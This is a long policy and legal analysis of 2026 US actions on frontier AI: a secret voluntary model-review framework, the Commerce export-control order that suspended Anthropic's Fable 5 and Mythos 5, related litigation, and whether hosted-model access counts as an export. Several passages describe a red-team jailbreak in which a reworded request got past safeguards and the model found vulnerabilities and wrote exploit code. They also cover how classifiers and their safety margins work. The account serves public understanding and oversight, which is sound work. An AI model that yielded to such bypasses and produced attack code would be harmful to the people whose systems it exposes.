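On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. It made similar requests about GOLD EAGLE. By the end of August it had received no documents. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director answered on timing, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group sued on 1 September and asked the court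 to order disclosure by the end of that month. The group argued that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones, and that investors were making commitments under rules they could not read.

CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, and the White House had announced no revision by then.

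### Arguments for and against a voluntary scheme

Frazier and Rozenshtein defended the scheme in late May, when it appeared to have been abandoned. They considered it about as mild as a serious response to dangerous models could be, since it was voluntary and mostly concerned the government's own defences. It would let defenders repair flaws before a model reached the public. They argued that if an AI-enabled attack came first, a White House with no process would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. They also thought that large companies might hesitate to use new models whose risks nobody had examined.

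A voluntary scheme is also quick to set up, because a president can invite companies to cooperate without waiting for Congress. He cannot create a licensing power by executive order unless a statute authorizes it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein admitted that the scheme had drawbacks. A company that takes part releases its models later than rivals that do not. Officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some businesses over others, and a voluntary programme can become the model for a compulsory one. They judged these drawbacks acceptable because the alternative was government access through private channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless".

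The secrecy of the August framework undermines this defence. The participating companies now have written terms, but everyone else knows little more than before. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public that only the technology companies may read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of trust in institutions.

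Secrecy may also help the largest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the terms can plan its security, staffing and launch dates around them, and three companies commented on the terms before they were final. Nolan found smaller laboratories worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. But many developers with less advanced systems will probably never face a review, so they can release models while the leaders wait. Which effect is larger will depend on whether customers treat the review as a mark of quality, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

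The Center for American Progress is the main source of the charge that the scheme is voluntary only in name. It treats the export-control action against Anthropic as a threat to other developers. The think tank also describes how an administration could abuse the power to choose partners. In its hypothetical example, officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, and the public might never find out. The Center concedes that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to write the rules for doing so.

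Companies might feel obliged to take part even without a threat. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) predicts that participation may become an industry norm. For instance, a bank choosing between two models might well prefer the one the NSA has examined.

According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico in June that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts they needed. He said this left them with an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. The August framework partly addresses this complaint by giving companies a procedure. But if its main terms are as vague as the leaks suggest, officials will still rely heavily on their own judgement.

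The administration denies that it is regulating AI. In September, Trump defended his hands-off policy and dismissed warnings of disaster, citing competition with China (Johnson 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). On 1 October, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulation and called for closer work with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). His office had helped design the framework and was one of the four bodies that Protect Democracy was suing for access to it.

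## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order and almost two months before officials finished the review framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Anthropic switched off both for every customer that night. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

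### The launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore the main thing keeping ordinary subscribers from the kind of hacking ability that Anthropic had refused to sell to the public in April.

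In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

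Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both accounts come from Anthropic's side, and they differ on whether the government approved the release or only didn't object, but officials clearly knew the launch was coming.

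On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. The complaint was odd coming from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations. Anthropic later confirmed that Amazon's researchers had written the report.

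The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. Eastern call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

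### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it or transferring it within the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, as Dawn reported from a copy that Reuters had seen.

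The requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic had no licence. To comply with the letter while still serving Americans, it would have had to know every user's nationality. Location doesn't establish nationality, because a Canadian working in Chicago is still a foreign person. Anthropic also couldn't easily tell who was using a business customer's account or reading the answers inside another company's software. Anthropic said it could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

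The rule's breadth fits poorly with its stated purpose. Anthropic was already blocking access from China, so most of the people who lost Fable 5 were Americans, citizens of allied countries or foreigners living in the United States. The government could answer that people can get around such blocks. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April had used information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). That is a reason to doubt Anthropic's controls, but requiring a licence for every Canadian and Briton is a very broad remedy.

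The letter also affected Anthropic's own workforce, because many foreign-born staff needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein notes that export controls of this kind apply to employees who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. He warns that a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, in the longer term, make it hard for American companies to recruit abroad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories would go home. The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so the affected employees could still use them.

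### The dispute over the flaw

David Sacks gave the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the jailbreak. He found the refusal hard to reconcile with the company's reputation for caution, since Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

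Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results minor. Amazon's researchers had worded a request so that the safeguards did not stop it, and Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

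Sacks is probably right that Anthropic refused. Neither of the company's public statements denies it, and its own source described a 90-minute deadline that the company evidently let pass. The source disputes how much the government had explained by then, and a company that has just launched its best product might reasonably want to see the evidence before withdrawing it. But one person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

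The evidence on the flaw itself favours Anthropic. The company tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If those results are correct, the order withheld from Chinese intelligence an ability that a Chinese model already offered. The results are Anthropic's own, though the company reviewed the report with Amazon and the government before publishing them.

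Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that she considered the technique easy but said the work it unlocked was exactly what defenders need from AI. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) likewise reports that Amazon's concern centred on small demonstrations of an exploit, which security teams often write to understand and fix a flaw.

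Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". This argument only partly helps Anthropic, which says that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model, but that Fable 5, with its safeguards on, gives the public none of that advantage.

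Whether that claim holds depends on what a successful jailbreak implies about requests nobody has tried. Anthropic's safeguard classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A user can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, and Anthropic says that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this kind.

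Sacks argues that a bypass leading towards a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Anthropic could not prove that no worse bypass existed, and it acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, but every developer is in that position. Anthropic warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would stop nearly all new releases.

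An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was treated differently because other models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the same small flaw is more worrying in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5 because Fable 5's safeguards restrict more powerful abilities. This is a better argument than the one about the flaw itself, but it applied equally on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead.

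Officials also gave several reasons for the order, and each implied a different end to it. Sacks wanted a patch, which could take days. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick described a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which has no obvious end date. Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the Fable jailbreak.

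### Partial relief on 26 June and the lifting on 30 June

Negotiations began immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. Lutnick held regular calls with the company, according to Dawn.

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed barred. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

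The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had access to the model, because officials could vet a list of named organisations but not hundreds of millions of people. Exempting the partners' foreign employees also removed the problem that had caused the shutdown, because nobody at a listed organisation had to prove their nationality.

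Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The evaluation came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, and the cloud platforms were to follow.

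| Dates | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | US organisations on Lutnick's list |
| From 1 July | The public, with a stricter classifier | The listed US organisations, with talks on adding others |

Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its remaining partners, at home or abroad, but it was again subject to an informal requirement. On 30 June, it said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access.

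*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own, longer list also promises designated officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and company staff to work alongside government testers. The company also agreed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government tests. Some of this was work the company was already doing. The list has no deadlines or penalties, and Anthropic had a stronger incentive to cooperate in the possibility that Lutnick could send another letter.

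The technical condition was a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities, and the classifier only catches requests to do so.

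The new classifier also led to more mistaken refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had written in June that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic could block the technique, but the extra refusals support her second claim.

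Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the department had shut down a model that its own experts considered well protected. This could still be consistent, because strong safeguards may be too weak for a very dangerous model. But the new classifier then looks more like a way for both sides to end the dispute than a major gain in safety.

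The lack of an agreed industry scale for the severity of jailbreaks was an obstacle throughout. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others can learn the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure but high on the last, since journalists had published it within days. A scale would have made the June argument more orderly, though people would still have disagreed about how to weigh a low score on one measure against a high score on another.

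### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost access to Fable 5 but could still use Opus 4.8. For most people this was an inconvenience, as they had used the new model for only three days. Businesses that had already built on it were worse off. Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed that each day without the model disrupted its product and operations (Gizmodo, *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

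Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. A company that had never asked which of its programmers were foreign nationals might now have to, in case a future letter covered a model it relied on.

Security teams lost more than most customers, because Mythos 5 was a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. The open letter called it "dangerous" to take the best capabilities away from defenders while adversaries were advancing. The partial relief helped only the organisations on the American list. Partners in allied countries had to wait longer, and Axios reported that the loss had stunted their cyber capabilities. The government wanted to keep adversaries from using the model for attacks, but for two weeks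 it also cut off American hospitals, banks and software makers that might have used it for defence.

The order also gave a Chinese competitor a small advantage. While Fable 5 was offline, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had the highest score among accessible models on AA-Briefcase, a test of tasks that take weeks, according to Tom's Hardware. GLM-5.2 led only because Fable 5 was unavailable, and Fable 5 regained first place when it came back online.

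The timing was bad for Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May and which had just filed confidentially to list its shares. Fortune (2026) observed that open hostility with the administration could hinder the listing, as could the risk that officials might switch off the company's models again at will. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly, even on a flaw it considered trivial.

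Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. He contrasted the order with the administration's willingness to export advanced AI chips to China.

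### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, four members of Congress put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The signatories were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked what evidence supported the order, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the letter, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide. They did not call for the government to lift the order. They requested answers by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of the partial relief.

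In his letters, Lutnick named the models and the risk but gave no threshold for unacceptable risk, and Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. A developer would need to know both to avoid another order. If the department had published a threshold, a company could test its own model against it before launch.

The order did not go through interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. The Bureau can therefore issue one without any other agency agreeing that the risk is real or that the remedy fits it. Whether the law allowed the order is a separate dispute.

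Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Less than a day passed between Amazon's first call and Lutnick's letter, which makes a thorough new assessment hard to believe. CAISI could have relied on its pre-launch tests, but those had not led anyone to stop the release.

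Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules for all of them. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. That is the clearest official statement that the voluntary scheme is backed by a threat. The case is a slightly strange one to draw that lesson from, because Anthropic had given the government access to Fable 5 before launch and still received the letter.

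### The Pentagon's blacklist and the charge of retaliation

Many people suspected that the export-control order was a punishment, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since the winter. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarizes these events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and describes the government's evidence for these steps as "slim".

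Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. But the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

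The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation before her as unconstitutional retaliation. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it probably would not have done if it feared sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation 2–1. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats a contractor's open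 enforcement of its own restrictions as a supply-chain risk.

Both rulings stood in November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

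None of these rulings concerns the June export order, which came from a different department under a different law, but they make the suspicion of retaliation reasonable. Some officials encouraged that suspicion. Hegseth celebrated the order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. An unnamed source told Axios that it had not helped that Anthropic consulted Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on whether a jailbreak is dangerous. The source said it also had not helped that Chris Krebs vouched for her analysis. Trump had fired Krebs as head of CISA during his first term, after Krebs contradicted his claims of election fraud.

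Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes and wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Two facts support him. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The Commerce Department also lifted the order after 18 days, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court months later. Hostility may help explain why officials acted so quickly and broadly on thin evidence, but it does not easily explain why they settled so soon. Legion's lawsuit might have forced the government to produce its records on the decision, but the company withdrew it before a judge could rule.

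## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The order against Anthropic depended on an untested legal claim that a company exports an AI model when it lets a foreigner use it, even if the model never leaves the company's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order extends laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the "mere usage" of AI models. The claim, if correct, lets the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of a hosted model with a single letter, but otherwise most of the June order had no legal basis.

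### From the statute to the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute behind American controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether a company needs a licence can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

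An "is informed" letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately, without writing a new rule or inviting public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS uses such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors. A typical letter tells a chip supplier that it needs a licence to sell to particular Chinese customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person.

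HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the four kinds of transaction that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered: moving the model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export.

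The deemed-export rule applies when someone in the United States releases "technology" or source code to a person who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The government must therefore show both that the item is technology or source code and that a release took place.

### What the two cited provisions permit

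Lutnick relied on one regulation and one section of the statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of its reaching a military-intelligence user, or serving a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS needs to find only such a risk, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis.

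The regulation concerns particular users in particular countries, so it is a poor basis for an order covering every foreigner. If BIS could justify such an order because a hostile intelligence service might hide behind an account in a friendly country, it could also impose a worldwide ban on anything a buyer could resell, and the list of countries would no longer limit its power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

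50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It supports a broad order better than the other provision does, because it isn't tied to a list of countries and a frontier model is easy to describe as an emerging technology. But it only lets the department add a new technology to those it controls, and the department must still show that an export, re-export or transfer has taken place. Harvard Law Review concludes that neither provision makes access to a model an export.

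### A prompt from California

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa writes software in San Jose. She pastes part of a payment program into Fable 5 and asks it to find and fix the bugs. The model runs in a data centre in Oregon and sends back corrected code and a short explanation.

She is a foreign person under the EAR. Nothing has left the country, so the government can call this an export only under the deemed-export rule, which would treat it as an export to India. The government would have to say what Anthropic released to her, and could point to the weights, the model's answer or the use of the model.

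If she sent the same prompt while visiting her parents in Bangalore, the deemed-export rule would not apply. The government would have to argue that Anthropic had sent something controlled out of the United States, even though the model would still be in Oregon and only its answer would have gone to India.

### The weights

The government's legal case is strongest for the weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export-control law because they are the actual technology. Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. If so, a foreign Anthropic researcher who works directly with the weights and is not a permanent resident would be receiving a deemed export, and the department could require a licence for it.

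However, no customer, including the engineer in San Jose, receives the weights. A control on the weights would therefore restrict some of Anthropic's staff but not change any subscriber's access. It might not cover all the foreign staff, since an employee who uses Claude through the same interface as customers doesn't receive the weights either.

Lutnick's letter also restricted the "model" without mentioning weights. Mayer Brown notes that if the model is the controlled item, this would be the first time the department has treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The weights were not on the control list because the Trump administration had abandoned the Biden-era rule that would have added them. An interim control could cover the weights, but it would still not apply to people who only send prompts.

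### The answers

The engineer receives the model's answer, though not its weights. ECRA defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Rozenshtein points out that this arguably covers some of a model's output. If Fable 5 had given the engineer instructions for building a controlled tool for breaking into computers, those instructions might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released them to her. This theory also matches the officials' stated fear that the model would write attacks.

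Most answers from a hosted model, such as corrected payment code, aren't necessary for building or using any controlled item. Mayer Brown observes that the letter did not identify any controlled items that the models were needed for. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter restricted two named models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. An answer also does not exist until somebody asks for it, so a ban imposed beforehand restricts only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

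Rozenshtein thinks the government could defend a complete ban only as a precaution. If Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers, the government might have to stop all answers. The legality of the order would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, and the available evidence on that favours Anthropic. The department could also have written a narrower order requiring a licence only for specified kinds of attack code. Anthropic could have tried to comply by blocking that code for everyone, without having to learn any user's nationality.

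### Access itself

Lutnick's letter fits best with the theory that access itself is the export, because it barred foreigners from using the models, regardless of what they asked for. The best argument for this theory is that a foreign intelligence service that can ask a model to write exploits may not need the model's weights to do harm. American law already restricts some services of this kind. For example, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover certain "cloud-based services".

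BIS had long taken the opposite position on export controls. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. Freshfields notes that remote access can be an export if it gives the user access to controlled technology. An engineer abroad who opens a controlled design file on an American server has received the design, but the engineer in San Jose received only the model's output.

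The meaning of "release" also weakens the government's argument. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not count because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review describes a typical release as the transfer of something like source code. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

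The EAR's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write readable source code, and computers run a translated version called object code, which people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A company in California can therefore give a foreign employee a complete working program in object code without making a deemed export. The engineer using Fable 5 gets much less, since she has no copy of the model in any form. This comparison applies only to people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic's main argument would be that the model stayed on its servers.

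### The argument from distillation

The government would most likely reply that access can become a transfer through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic has helped this argument by frequently warning that foreign developers, such as DeepSeek, have extracted its models' capabilities this way.

Harvard Law Review argues, again by comparison with object code, that the mere possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, though slowly and inefficiently. The EAR nevertheless do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export.

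That answer is convincing for the engineer who sends a single prompt, but less convincing for a laboratory that sends millions through fake accounts. The laboratory gains something valuable, a new model with some of the same abilities, but BIS would have to explain why training that model counts as receiving Fable 5. A rule against distillation could also target bulk querying directly, which Lutnick's order did not do. The R Street Institute points out that nothing in the order stopped an American from sending the model's answers to a foreigner.

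Under existing law, the arguments against treating access as an export are stronger than the arguments for it. The government could have tried a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies the Treasury's sanctions and covers more than exports. According to Harvard Law Review, that act would be an even weaker basis. It bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

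Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control for AI models in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Developers would then know which technical thresholds concerned the government, and it would be clearer which models BIS regulates. BIS would still need a legal basis for treating remote use as an export.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to supply that basis. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before Lutnick's letter. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) said that BIS did not consider providing cloud computing services to be an export.

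The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate remote access in addition to exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person using a network to reach an item subject to ECRA from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Access counts only if the person acts at least negligently and the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

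The engineer in San Jose could fall under this definition even though she never left California, because she and the model are in different places. The department would no longer need to prove a release. The bill does not settle whether a model is an item subject to the act, so the department would still have to show that it is.

The bill's sponsors were concerned about Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips but can often rent time on them in data centres in other countries. The Senate version, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is closer to that purpose. According to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*, it covers foreigners who use rented cloud infrastructure to reach technology on the Commerce Control List. A subscription to Fable 5 isn't rented infrastructure in the usual sense, and the model was not on the list, so the Senate version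 would probably not have authorised the June order.

Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks power over remote access, since otherwise Congress would not need to grant it. The government could reply that Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify existing powers. McCormick's announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), says only that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access. A bill that only one chamber had passed would not bind a court, but together with BIS's advisory opinions, it is good evidence of how Congress and the department understood the law before June.

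The House version would add few safeguards against another sudden order. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access but would not need their approval. This duty concerns regulations, so it might not apply to a private letter to one company.

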